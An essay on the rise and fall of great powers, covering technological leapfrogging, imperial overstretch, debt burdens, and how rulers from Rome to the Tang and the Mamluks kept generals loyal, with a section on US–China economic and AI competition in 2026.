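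The United States guarded the atomic bomb much more closely, but its monopoly lasted only four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949. A month before the Soviet test, American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki. Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet physicists already understood nuclear fission, and after Hiroshima they knew that a bomb would work. Britain, which Congress had cut off from American nuclear secrets in 1946, tested a bomb in 1952.

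The United States also gained less from its nuclear monopoly than one might expect. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb and the United States had dozens.

One man could memorize how to build a spinning machine and take the knowledge abroad. Many modern techniques are much harder to transfer because they depend on the habits of thousands of engineers, as Brooks and Wohlforth argue about quiet submarines.

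### Why a leader might miss the next technology

Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon proposed that a leader falls behind because it is good at the old technology. In their model, workers become more productive with practice, and what they learn spreads to other firms in their own country but not abroad. In normal times this learning widens the lead. Then somebody invents a technique that will eventually be better but is at first less productive than the old one is for experienced workers.

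Suppose workers in the leading country earn 2 a day and those in the following country earn 1. The table shows how many pieces a worker makes in a day, and the wage cost of each piece:

| | Old technique | New technique at first |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 pieces, 0.20 each | 6 pieces, 0.33 each |
| Follower | 4 pieces, 0.25 each | 6 pieces, 0.17 each |

The leader's firms keep the old technique, because switching would raise their costs. The follower's firms could not compete before, but with the new technique they undercut the leader. If practice eventually lets their workers make 20 pieces a day, the follower becomes the richer country, and another country can later overtake it in the same way.

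Firms in the leading country have good reason to keep the old technique, since a firm that switched early would pay for the learning and its competitors would share the benefit. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could help by subsidising the switch. They also list four conditions for leapfrogging: wages differ widely between the countries, the new technique looks unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technique is of little use in the new one, and the new technique has plenty of room to improve.

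The Dutch case fits fairly well. Dutch wages were higher than English ones when Adam Smith compared them in 1776, and Dutch merchants stayed in shipping, banking and trade while the English took up cotton spinning. The American case fits badly, because plentiful land and scarce workers kept American wages above British ones for most of the nineteenth century. The economic historian Robert Allen even argues that the English mechanised spinning because their wages were high by European standards, which made machines that replaced workers worth buying.

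Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, has a more political explanation. It builds on a remark by the British historian Donald Cardwell, which Mokyr named Cardwell's law, that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period" (quoted in Econlib's *Cardwell’s Cage and How to Break Free*). Mokyr argues that new techniques always hurt somebody, and that the losers try to get guilds, courts or governments to block those techniques.

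The people who lose from new technology and resist it are mostly workers. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, Mokyr (1997) observes that owners of obsolete machines can buy the new ones. Lancashire mill owners who had valuable sites on rivers bought steam engines. But a fifty-year-old weaver can't easily replace the skill he learned at fifteen, and it is no comfort to him that his children will do well in the factory.

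Mokyr's *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* (1994) simulated this struggle. Under fairly general assumptions, an economy on its own always ended in stagnation, because once the opponents of new techniques had won completely, nothing could dislodge them. When several economies competed, technology as a whole kept advancing. In an essay excerpted in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell’s Law* (2012), Mokyr explains that if a government suppresses an invention, a rival may adopt it and the inventor may move there. On this account, rivals make a leader easier to overtake but also keep it inventive, while a power without rivals could stagnate and still stay in charge.

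The British record gives Mokyr only partial support. When the Luddites smashed textile machines from 1811, the government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime, so the opponents of new techniques lost while Britain was leading. By Buera and colleagues' count, Britain's inventions per head later stopped rising, but they see no obvious decline in its institutions that would explain this. Their count for the United States rises from its founding to the end of the twentieth century, which seems too long to be called a "historically short period".

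Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power shifts to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest. He thinks most accounts overstate the importance of who invents things. A general-purpose technology has uses in almost every industry, as electricity does. The benefits take decades to appear, because firms have to redesign their work around it. The first American power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors provided only about 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in 1919.

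Germany before 1914 is Ding's best evidence. It made most of the world's synthetic dyes and led in scientific chemistry, yet the United States drew further ahead. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which let American firms make interchangeable parts for products from sewing machines to cars, and to colleges that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. The estimate that barriers to adoption explain most differences in output also supports him. But the United States had more people and land than Germany and a far larger home market, so it would probably have passed Britain even if it had spread machine tools more slowly. Ding's theory rests on three industrial revolutions, which are too few to separate these causes.

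### When the leader held on

The Soviet Union grew quickly after 1945 by moving farm workers into factories and investing a very large share of its income. In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, Paul Samuelson suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output as early as 1984. In the 1980 edition he moved the earliest date to 2002. By Maddison's estimates, Soviet output rose from 35 per cent of the American level in 1950 to about 43 per cent in 1973. At that pace the Soviet Union would have needed about ninety more years to catch up, and by 1990 its output had fallen back to about 34 per cent of the American level.

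The Soviet Union could concentrate its best people on a few goals, and it put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. It was much worse at spreading techniques through ordinary industry. A factory manager who stopped production to install new machines risked missing the output target on which his bonus depended. He also had no competitors who might take his customers.

Japan came much closer. Its output per head rose from 18 per cent of the American level in 1950 to 73 per cent in 1979. If it had kept gaining at that rate, it would have caught up around 1986. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, that American officials feared Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power. As late as 1993, Brezis and colleagues wrote that Japan might be overtaking the United States.

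By then Japan's growth had nearly stopped. Share and land prices had collapsed after 1990, banks kept lending to firms that could not repay, and the working-age population soon began to shrink. Japan was also nearing the best existing techniques, so it had less to copy. Ding adds that American universities trained many more software engineers, which helped American firms in every industry use computers, while Japan did best at making chips.

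American pressure probably had some effect too. In 1985 Japan agreed to let the yen rise, which made its exports more expensive, and in 1986 it agreed to limit its sales of cheap chips. Japan relied on the United States for its defence, so these requests were hard to refuse. But Japan had only half as many people as the United States, so the average Japanese would have had to produce twice as much as the average American for the two countries' total output to match.

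### The United States and China in 2026

China has the large population that Japan lacked, and it does not rely on American protection. Whether it has overtaken the United States depends on the measure of output. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* reports International Monetary Fund projections for 2026 of $31.8 trillion for the United States and about $20.7 trillion for China at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity, which adjusts for China's lower prices, puts China ahead by $11.7 trillion, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026). It is better for comparing what each government can buy at home, such as soldiers' labour and locally built ships, while market rates are better for comparing what each can buy or finance abroad. The average Chinese person is still much poorer, with about a sixth of American output per head at market rates and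 a third at purchasing power parity.

The same projections put 2026 growth at 4.16 per cent in China and 2.10 per cent in the United States. If this difference lasted, Chinese output would match American output at market exchange rates in about 21 years. If the difference halved, it would take about 42. Over shorter periods, exchange rates and prices can matter more than growth. Chinese output fell from about three-quarters of American output at market rates in 2021 to under two-thirds by 2026, although China grew faster in between. A weaker yuan and higher American inflation explain most of that fall.

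China has caught up in research on several measures. It produced more than 35 per cent of the papers in leading journals in 2022, more than the United States or the European Union, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. It also received nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents in 2024–25, though patent counts are a poor measure of value. About 37 per cent of the top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones.

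American companies have far more money to spend on AI. Private investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, but these figures leave out spending by the Chinese government, an estimated $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run data centres. It is mainly short of the most advanced chips.

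The American restrictions on selling those chips to China resemble Britain's ban on exporting textile machines, but are harder to evade. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. China can retaliate in a way that the young United States could not, as it did in 2025 by limiting rare-earth exports.

In December 2026 the strongest AI models available to the public were American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. American models also had most of the world's users. In August 2025 they received 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot websites, according to a study by the research institute RAND cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. But the Chinese share had jumped from about 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after the company DeepSeek released a new model early that year, then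 fell back to about 6 per cent. Users evidently switch quickly when a rival offers a good or cheap model.

If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in the best model matters less than how widely each country uses AI. He argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. But Microsoft ranked the United States only twenty-fourth by the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The ranking measures how many people use AI at all, whereas Ding is mainly concerned with whether firms reorganise their work around it, as American factories eventually did with electric motors.

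## Does expansion end up costing more than it yields?

Slow growth hurts a leading power most when it still has to defend everything it took on while it was richer. The historian Paul Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch" in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which covers the leading states since 1500. Kennedy argued that a state acquires most of its colonies, allies and bases while its economy is strongest. Other economies then grow faster, but the state still has to defend its commitments, which leaves it less to invest, as Gilpin also argued. Kennedy was mainly concerned with the gap between what a state has promised to defend and what its economy can support.

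The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued more broadly in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, soldiers and rules. They tend to choose the cheap and effective solutions first, so later ones cost more and achieve less. A kingdom's first irrigation canal may double its harvest, but its tenth may water only a poor hillside. Eventually the society spends nearly everything it has on keeping itself running and has no reserve for a drought or an invasion. Many of its people may then be better off without the central government.

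Kennedy argues that great powers get into trouble because they have rivals, while Tainter argues that a society would face rising costs even if it were alone in the world. Tainter thought a society could collapse only if it had no strong neighbour ready to take it over. A great power with too many commitments can drop some of them, but a society with Tainter's problem finds it harder to cut back because people have come to depend on its expensive solutions. Tainter's theory is difficult to test because nobody has a good measure of how complex a society is or what it gains from the complexity.

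### Distance and the cost of the last province

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding pointed out that a state is strongest at home and weakens as its forces travel, because they use up food, money and time on the way. He called this the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose an empire has a strength of 100 at its capital and loses 2 for every 100 kilometres. A rival 3,000 kilometres away has a strength of 60 and loses it at the same rate. Each has a strength of 50 at a point 2,500 kilometres from the imperial capital, and beyond that point the rival is stronger.

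The cost of the journey matters more than its length. In the early nineteenth century Britain could supply Calcutta by sea in about five months, but no ship could reach Kabul. In January 1842 Afghan fighters destroyed a force of about 4,500 British and Indian soldiers as it retreated from Kabul.

Empires can grow larger when messages travel better. By Taagepera's measurements, no state before 650 BC covered more than 1.1 million square kilometres, but Persia soon reached 5.5 million. He credits its messenger relay stations and a new skill at giving governors real power without letting them become independent.

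A simple model shows how rising costs limit expansion, though its numbers are only an illustration. Let A be the territory an empire holds. Each unit yields 10 in revenue, but total costs are A², because each new unit is farther away and harder to defend than the one before:

surplus = 10A − A²

| Territory (A) | Revenue | Cost | Surplus | Surplus if revenue falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
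| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| 8 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 81 | 9 | −9 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −20 |

The surplus peaks at A = 5. An empire at A = 9 still has a surplus of 9, so its treasury looks sound, but the ninth unit brought in 10 and raised costs by 17. If a plague then cuts revenue per unit by 20 per cent, the surplus becomes a deficit of 9. An empire that had stopped at 5 would still have a surplus of 15 after the same plague. Overexpansion can therefore stay hidden for a long time, and when the deficit appears, people may blame only the plague.

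This argument assumes that costs rise faster than territory, but they may not. If an empire is roughly round and its main expense is guarding the frontier, quadrupling its territory only doubles the frontier. A large empire would therefore be cheaper to defend per square kilometre than a small one.

### Do larger empires fall sooner?

Taagepera found no tendency for larger empires to fall sooner among seventy-eight large states that had run their full course, which suggests that size itself is not the problem. Their median duration was 130 years, with no upward or downward trend over five thousand years. In his figures for the ancient world, published in *Size and Duration of Empires Growth-Decline Curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.* (1978), the last great Assyrian empire held about 1.0 million square kilometres and lasted some 80 years at close to that size, while Egypt's New Kingdom held 0.8 million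 and lasted about 500.

The speed of expansion seems to matter slightly more. Taagepera defines an empire's rise time, R, as the years it takes to grow from 20 to 80 per cent of its maximum size. On average, an empire lasts about 25 × √R years, so one that rises in 25 years would last about 125 years, and one that takes 100 years would last about 250. But the correlation is weak, and half of all large states last longer than the formula predicts.

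Taagepera (1978) reports in *Size and Duration of Empires* that Rome, the Ottomans, Russia and the United States all grew along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approached a stable maximum. Growth would slow like this if each new territory were less worthwhile than the last, but an ocean or a strong neighbour would produce the same curve. The lack of a link between size and duration doesn't rule out overstretch either. Rulers who could hold more land probably took more, so a large empire may have been no more stretched than a small one.

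### Roman conquests and Roman silver

Rome's early conquests were very profitable. In 167 BC, after its army brought home the treasure of Macedon, the Senate stopped collecting the direct tax on Roman citizens in Italy. Later conquests offered less. The geographer Strabo, writing around the time of Augustus, thought that tribute from Britain would roughly equal the cost of the soldiers needed to collect it. The emperor Claudius invaded anyway in AD 43. He had come to power two years earlier with the support of the palace guard and needed a military success. A century later the historian Appian, who had worked in the imperial administration, wrote that even the part of Britain the Romans held was not profitable.

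The army probably took at least half of the Roman emperors' budget. Between Augustus and Caracalla, who died in 217, a legionary's basic pay at least tripled. Emperors met part of the cost by putting less silver in each coin, so they could pay more soldiers with the same amount of metal. The denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus and about half silver by 200. By 270, the coin that had largely replaced it contained less than 5 per cent silver.

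The coinage is weak evidence of overstretch, because Rome had added little territory since about 106. The main exception was northern Mesopotamia, which Septimius Severus annexed in the 190s. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, complained that it yielded very little, cost vast sums and involved Rome in constant wars. Most of the extra expense came from paying soldiers more and fighting stronger enemies on frontiers that Rome already had, while epidemics and civil wars reduced revenue. In the model, this is an empire that stays at 9 while its revenue falls and its costs rise.

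The western empire also survived for two centuries after the silver had gone. Diocletian and Constantine enlarged the army and the bureaucracy, raised taxes and introduced a reliable gold coin. Tainter argues that this recovery made the later collapse more likely, because the government had to take so much from farmers that some abandoned their land. The eastern half had much the same taxes and officials but lasted another thousand years, so their cost cannot fully explain Rome's fall, and historians have proposed many other causes.

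### Were Philip II's debts too large?

Habsburg Spain looks like an even clearer case. Its kings fought the Dutch, the Ottomans and the French. Silver from American mines supplied nearly 20 per cent of the crown's income in the sixteenth century, but the crown still ran out of money. In *Ferguson's Law*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2025) counts eight defaults between 1557 and 1662.

*The Sustainable Debts of Philip II* (Drelichman and Voth, 2010) argues that the king could sustain his borrowing. It reconstructs the 1566–1596 accounts of Castile, the kingdom that paid for most of his wars, and finds that Castile generally ran a primary surplus, meaning that its revenue exceeded all its spending apart from interest. Suppose a king owes 100 at 7 per cent interest and his revenue grows by 2 per cent a year. A primary surplus of 5 covers all but 2 of the 7 he owes in interest, so his debt grows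 only as fast as his revenue. He can continue like this indefinitely, although he may still run short of cash in a year when a war costs more than he planned.

The defaults were also milder than the word suggests, because the crown usually turned short-term loans from Genoese and other bankers into long-term bonds called *juros*. The bankers expected this and charged for it. According to Ferguson, their median return was 13.8 per cent, which helps explain why they kept lending to the king despite the defaults.

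The trouble became much worse under Philip's successors. The stock of *juros* grew 3.4 times between 1594 and 1687, while revenue stagnated. Interest on them took 52 per cent of Castile's revenue in 1667 and 87 per cent twenty years later. Revenue fell by 46 per cent between 1679 and 1687, which is enough to explain that whole increase, though Ferguson attributes it to too much borrowing. By then Spain had also fought the Dutch for eighty years without subduing them, and had lost Portugal. Once its income stopped growing, Spain could no longer afford to keep fighting for all of the empire it had been able to afford under Philip II.

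Its Dutch enemies held far less land but could borrow far more cheaply. Their debt rose from 50 million guilders in 1632 to 250 million in 1752, yet the interest rate fell as low as 2.5 per cent because lenders had little fear of default. How far a state can expand depends partly on whether lenders trust it to repay.

### Kennedy's warning and the Soviet collapse

Kennedy's book became a bestseller because it warned that the United States could no longer defend all its allies at once. He argued that the country had taken on these alliances when it produced a much larger share of the world's output. When the book was published, the United States was spending about 6 per cent of its national income on its military.

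Four years later, the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its economy was roughly a third the size of the American one, so matching American military spending would have taken about 18 per cent of its income. Western estimates of its actual spending vary, but many are around 15 per cent or higher. The Soviet Union also sold oil to its allies in Eastern Europe below the world price for much of the 1970s, and fought in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989. Kennedy had described the Soviet economy's weaknesses, but he did not expect the Soviet leaders to give up their empire peacefully.

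Events fit Kennedy's theory better than his warning about the United States. The Soviet Union, which had a much heavier military burden, fell first. American military spending then dropped to about 3 per cent of national income by the end of the 1990s, and in 2002 Kennedy wrote in the *Financial Times* that it was astonishing for the country to be the only superpower so cheaply. But overstretch cannot have been the only cause of the Soviet collapse, because the Soviet Union had carried a heavy military burden for decades.

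### When interest costs more than the armed forces

Niall Ferguson has revived this warning by proposing that any great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defence risks ceasing to be a great power. He calls this Ferguson's Law, after the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson. A government can postpone buying a warship, but it frightens its lenders if it misses an interest payment. Rising interest payments therefore tend to squeeze military spending, which rivals then notice.

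The United States began spending more on interest than on defence in 2024, when interest took 3.1 per cent of national income and defence 3.0 per cent. Between 1962 and 1989, interest had averaged 1.8 per cent and defence 6.4 per cent. *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026) reports that net interest rose by 8 per cent to $1.05 trillion, or 3.2 per cent of national income, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. In the first ten months of that year, the government spent $931 billion on interest and $804 billion on defence, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Fortune (2026) points out that a proposed defence budget of $1.5 trillion would put defence ahead again, but only for a while, because official forecasters expect interest to reach $2.1 trillion by 2036.

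It could rise faster than that. Ma notes that more than $10 trillion of the debt is due within twelve months. Each extra percentage point of interest on that portion would cost about $100 billion a year.

In Ferguson's own cases, countries that spent more on debt than on defence fared very differently. By one estimate that he cites, Britain spent 55 per cent of its budget on debt and 37 per cent on its army and navy in 1792, shortly before the long wars with France that it eventually won. France had spent 43 per cent on debt and about 25 per cent on its War Department in 1780, nine years before its revolution, but it paid about 2.4 percentage points more than Britain to borrow. The United States also spent more on debt than on defence in the 1920s, when it was becoming the strongest country in the world, because it owed money from the First World War and had little reason to keep a large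 army.

The American debt also differs from the overstretch Kennedy described. The largest items in the budget are Social Security, which is mainly pensions, and Medicare, which is health care for older people. Defence takes about half the share of national income it did when he wrote. Interest on the debt could still force the United States to give up commitments, but it is weak evidence that those commitments cost more than they yield.

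### Why rulers go too far

In the model, an empire that expands from A = 8 to 9 gains 10 in revenue but pays 17 in new costs, a loss of 7. The political scientist Jack Snyder explained in *Myths of Empire* (1991) why a government might expand anyway. Suppose a group of officers and merchants would receive 4 of the new revenue, as salaries and contracts, and pay a tenth of the new costs. They would gain 2.3. The rest of the population would lose 9.3 in total, but each person would lose too little to organise against the plan.

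Such groups can also trade support and end up with more expansion than any of them wanted. Snyder's main example is Germany before 1914. Landowners got tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia. The navy and the steel companies got battleships, which alarmed Britain. The army got a plan to attack France through Belgium at the start of any war. Germany might have managed one of these quarrels, but together they helped unite Russia, Britain and France against it.

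To win public support, these coalitions claimed that conquest would pay for itself, that enemies would back down, or that losing one outpost would mean losing them all. Some leaders came to believe these claims. Snyder thought the danger of overexpansion was greatest where a few narrow interest groups shared power, as in Germany and later in Japan. He expected democracies to correct themselves sooner, because voters who pay for an empire can remove the government. The United States did eventually leave Vietnam, but only after years of fighting.

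### Can a declining power pull back?

Retrenchment means cutting commitments abroad to match a state's means. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), MacDonald and Parent studied eighteen cases of a great power falling in economic rank. They found that the state retrenched in eleven to fifteen cases, depending on how strictly retrenchment is defined. States that were declining faster generally cut more. Six of the fifteen later regained their old rank, while none of the other three did.

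This is good evidence that governments often can pull back and that Snyder's coalitions do not always win, but weaker evidence that pulling back restores a state's position. Even if retrenchment made no difference, there would be about a 27 per cent chance of all six recoveries falling among the fifteen that retrenched. Hardly any of the eighteen were falling from first place, because the United States has had the largest economy for nearly the whole period, and a leader may find retreat harder than a middling power does.

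Britain between the world wars shows how military retrenchment can ease a state's finances but leave it less able to deter a rival. In 1922 Britain agreed to limit its battleship fleet to the size of the American one. In 1933, according to Ferguson, it spent 5.5 per cent of national income on debt interest and only 2.4 per cent on its armed forces. Falling interest rates and new borrowing allowed it to rearm from the mid-1930s, and by 1937 it was again spending more on defence than on interest. But Hitler rearmed faster over the same years, and the British increase did not deter him from invading Poland in 1939.

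After 1945 Britain gave up India, Palestine and eventually most of its other colonies. Ferguson thinks this probably made it stronger militarily, because it no longer had to police them. The Soviet retreat went much worse. Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, which encouraged independence movements inside the Soviet Union, and within two years its fifteen republics had separated.

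A retreat can also endanger the ruler who orders it. In 117 the emperor Hadrian gave up the land in Mesopotamia that his predecessor Trajan had just conquered, and the rest of the empire stayed intact. Within about a year the authorities had executed four former consuls, at least two of them leading generals under Trajan, for allegedly plotting against Hadrian.

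## Can a ruler keep governors, generals and guards loyal?

An army strong enough to defend an empire can also take it over, so a ruler who weakens his generals to protect himself also weakens his frontiers. Hadrian had good reason to fear generals. In 97 the palace guard mutinied against the emperor Nerva, who saved himself by adopting Trajan, the commander of an army in Germany. When Hadrian became emperor twenty years later, he could assume that other commanders remembered this.

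### The price of loyalty

A general who cares only about his own gain stays loyal if

W > pV − (1 − p)L

where W is his reward for loyalty, p the chance that a revolt would succeed, V the value of the prize and L the penalty for failure. If the throne is worth 100 and a failed revolt costs him 20, a general with a 30 per cent chance of success needs a reward of more than 16. If his chance rises to 50 per cent, he needs more than 40. Below about 17 per cent, the threat of punishment is enough and the ruler need not pay him anything extra. The most expensive generals are therefore the ones with the best troops, whom the ruler also needs most. Real soldiers also obey out of habit, or because they think the ruler has a right to command, and an obedient AI soldier would not want the throne at all.

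Harsh punishment deters revolt only if loyal generals feel safe. If a general expects a reward of 40 for loyalty but sees a 20 per cent chance that the ruler will wrongly punish him, at a loss of 20, loyalty is worth only 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 20 = 28. At even odds of success, he would now do better to rebel. In AD 67 Nero ordered his best general, Corbulo, to kill himself. The next year governors in Gaul and Spain revolted, and Nero lost the throne within months. One of those governors, Galba, had intercepted an order for his own death, according to the Roman biographer Suetonius.

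An empire also has many commanders. Rome usually had between 25 and 33 legions. If 25 commanders each have an independent 1 per cent chance of revolting in a given year, the chance of at least one revolt is about 22 per cent that year and about 92 per cent over ten years. Real revolts are not independent, because a successful one encourages others. Galba took power with the support of an army in Spain. Within about a year, the guard in Rome, the legions on the Rhine and the legions in the East had each put forward their own emperor.

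### The Praetorian Guard and the soldier emperors

Augustus created the Praetorian Guard to protect himself. The legions were on the frontiers, so these few thousand men were usually the strongest force near Rome. In AD 41 some of their officers killed Caligula, and guardsmen took his uncle Claudius to their camp and proclaimed him emperor. Claudius promised each guardsman 15,000 sesterces, and later emperors found it hard to take office without a similar gift.

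In March 193, guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline and had ruled for less than three months. His father-in-law, who was in their camp, started bidding for their support, while Didius Julianus, a rich senator, shouted higher offers from outside the wall. Julianus won by offering each man 25,000 sesterces, about twenty years of a legionary's basic pay.

The guard that made Julianus emperor could not keep him in power. Armies in Britain, on the Danube and in Syria supported their own governors instead. Septimius Severus, the governor closest to Rome, marched in from the Danube, and Julianus died after 66 days as emperor. Severus dismissed the whole guard and replaced it with men from his own legions. He also raised the army's pay, which made his soldiers more loyal but left the next emperor with a more expensive army.

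After 235 the frontier armies often made and killed emperors. Assassins killed 14 of the 26 who ruled in the next fifty years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why Roman Emperors Were More Likely to Be Assassinated During Droughts*. Persia and the Germanic peoples had become more dangerous, and no emperor could be on the Rhine, the Danube and the Euphrates at once, so he had to trust a general with a large army or leave a frontier exposed. In 260 the Persians captured the emperor Valerian, and the Rhine army proclaimed its general Postumus emperor. Postumus ruled Gaul, Britain and Spain for nine years, until his soldiers killed him because he would not let them loot Mainz. Valerian's son Gallienus built a cavalry force that could move quickly between frontiers. In 268 its commander rebelled, and while Gallienus was besieging him in Milan, other officers murdered Gallienus.

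### How long Roman emperors survived

Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied Roman emperors with the methods engineers use to predict when machine parts will fail. He looked at how long the 69 rulers of the united empire, from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, reigned and which of them died violently. *Time-to-death of Roman emperors followed distinct pattern* (2019), a press summary of his study, reports that 43 of them, or 62 per cent, died by assassination, by suicide or in combat. The risk of violent death was high in the first year of a reign, levelled off by the eighth and rose again after the twelfth. Machine parts often follow the same pattern, because faulty ones fail early and the rest last until they wear out.

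Saleh's fitted formula gives a new emperor about a 16 per cent chance of dying violently in his first year. The chance falls to about 4.5 per cent in the eighth year for an emperor who has survived seven, then rises to about 14 per cent in the fifteenth for one who has survived fourteen. Statisticians call this a hazard rate, the chance that a reign or a state ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now.

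Saleh's formula is taken from *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020), a reanalysis that criticises it for treating every emperor as certain to die violently, although many died of natural causes. Its own model allows for natural deaths and shows the risk falling until the thirteenth year, then jumping. One of the researchers suggested to Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research news service, that rivals may by then have given up hope of inheriting the throne. But the jump may not need an explanation, because the component of Saleh's formula that produces the later rise has a weight of only 12.4 per cent, equivalent to eight or nine emperors.

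Ramos and colleagues also found that emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who gained it in other ways, while an emperor's province of birth made no difference. This may be because soldiers were attached to the ruling family, but inheritance was also more common in quiet times, when any emperor would have been safer.

Saleh, quoted by Georgia Tech (2020), concluded that the killings of Roman emperors were mainly caused by something "intrinsic to the actors themselves", whose ambitions interacted with political and military conditions, rather than by the legions or the system of government. Data on the length of reigns cannot establish this. Every empire has had ambitious men, but few thrones were as dangerous as Rome's, which suggests that the way Rome organised its armies gave those men more opportunities.

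Hunger may have made Roman soldiers less loyal. Christian and Elbourne (2018), in *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, compared assassinations of emperors between 27 BC and AD 476 with rainfall near the north-eastern frontier, estimated from tree rings in France and Germany. They argue that the troops there ate food grown nearby, so a drought left them hungry and more willing to mutiny. A 20 per cent fall in rainfall raised the likelihood of an assassination in the following year by 0.11 standard deviations, according to Smithsonian magazine. If assassins killed an emperor in about one year in twenty-five, the likelihood would rise from 4 to about 6 per cent.

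Cornelius Christian's example in Live Science's *The Weird Reason Roman Emperors Were Assassinated* does not fit this explanation well. He says low rainfall in 69 turned Vitellius's troops against him. But most of Vitellius's Rhine soldiers had gone to Italy by then and fought for him, and Vespasian's soldiers killed him. In the same article, the historian Joseph Manning asked how the economists knew they had found the right mechanism.

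*Climate Change and Political Upheaval in Imperial Rome* (Olsson, 2026) compares 502 years of political events with a different climate record, taken from sea sediments off Italy. Dry periods had more usurpers but not significantly more changes of emperor. Drought may therefore have led more generals to try for the throne without helping them to win it. However, rainfall in Italy is a poor guide to the food supplies of soldiers on the Rhine.

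### An Lushan's revolt

In the early eighth century, the Tang dynasty replaced its part-time soldiers on China's frontiers with permanent professional armies, whose commanders also came to control local taxes and supplies. This worked well against the Turks and Tibetans. But by 755 one general, An Lushan, held three commands in the north-east and had more than a third of the frontier troops, while the forces around the capital were small and badly trained. An Lushan was of Sogdian and Turkic descent, and an earlier chief minister had favoured foreign-born generals, reportedly because they could not compete for his job.

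The next chief minister, Yang Guozhong, accused An of planning a revolt and had some of An's associates in the capital arrested and killed. This made it more dangerous for An to stay loyal but left his army intact. He rebelled in December 755 and took Luoyang, the second capital, about a month later.

The court's distrust then did more damage. The emperor executed two generals who had retreated to the Tong Pass, the main defence of his capital, Chang'an. Their replacement wanted to stay behind the fortifications, which the rebels could not break through. Yang feared the general would turn on him next, and persuaded the emperor to order an attack. The rebels destroyed the army, and the emperor fled. The emperor's own guards killed Yang on the road.

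The rebels had the same trouble with loyalty. An's son arranged his murder in 757, one of An's generals killed the son two years later, and that general's son had him killed in 761. The court ended the war in 763 partly by letting rebel commanders who surrendered keep their provinces. Several of them passed their posts to their sons and sent no taxes. The dynasty lasted until 907, when a military governor deposed its last emperor.

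### Slave soldiers in Egypt and the Ottoman Empire

Many Muslim rulers tried to avoid this danger by buying boys with no local ties and training them as soldiers. In the 1240s, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt built a regiment of perhaps a thousand such men, called mamluks, mostly from the steppes north of the Black Sea. He died in 1249 while a French crusade was invading Egypt, and his mamluks helped to defeat it. But their loyalty to the man who raised them did not pass to his son and heir, Turanshah. Turanshah then arrived, gave offices to his own followers and threatened the regiment's officers. They killed him in May 1250 and took power.

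The mamluks who became sultans were no safer. In 1260 Sultan Qutuz defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine, and on the way home a group of his officers murdered him. One of them, Baybars, took his place. The army nevertheless kept the Mongols out of Egypt and drove the last crusaders from the coast of Syria and Palestine, and the state survived until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. At first, sultans paid their officers by granting them the revenue from land, and could take these grants back. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes 2018) finds that land gradually moved out of this system, which left later sultans with less to offer or withhold.

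Slave armies may help explain why medieval Christian kings came to rule for longer than Muslim sultans. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs reigned in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500, and finds that the difference emerged after the eighth century, when reigns were of similar length. The paper attributes the difference to how rulers raised troops. European kings depended on landowners, who could bargain with them and limit their power, while a sultan with a slave army had less need of local notables.

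The throne is worth less when the king's power is limited. In the loyalty condition, a general with even odds of seizing the throne needs a reward of 40 to stay loyal when V is 100, but only 20 when V is 60. This would explain why the English barons who rebelled in 1215 first demanded a charter from King John rather than his crown, though they offered the crown to a French prince after John rejected the charter. The comparison between Europe and the Islamic world does not prove that slave armies shortened reigns, because the two regions also had different inheritance customs and the Islamic world suffered more invasions from the steppe.

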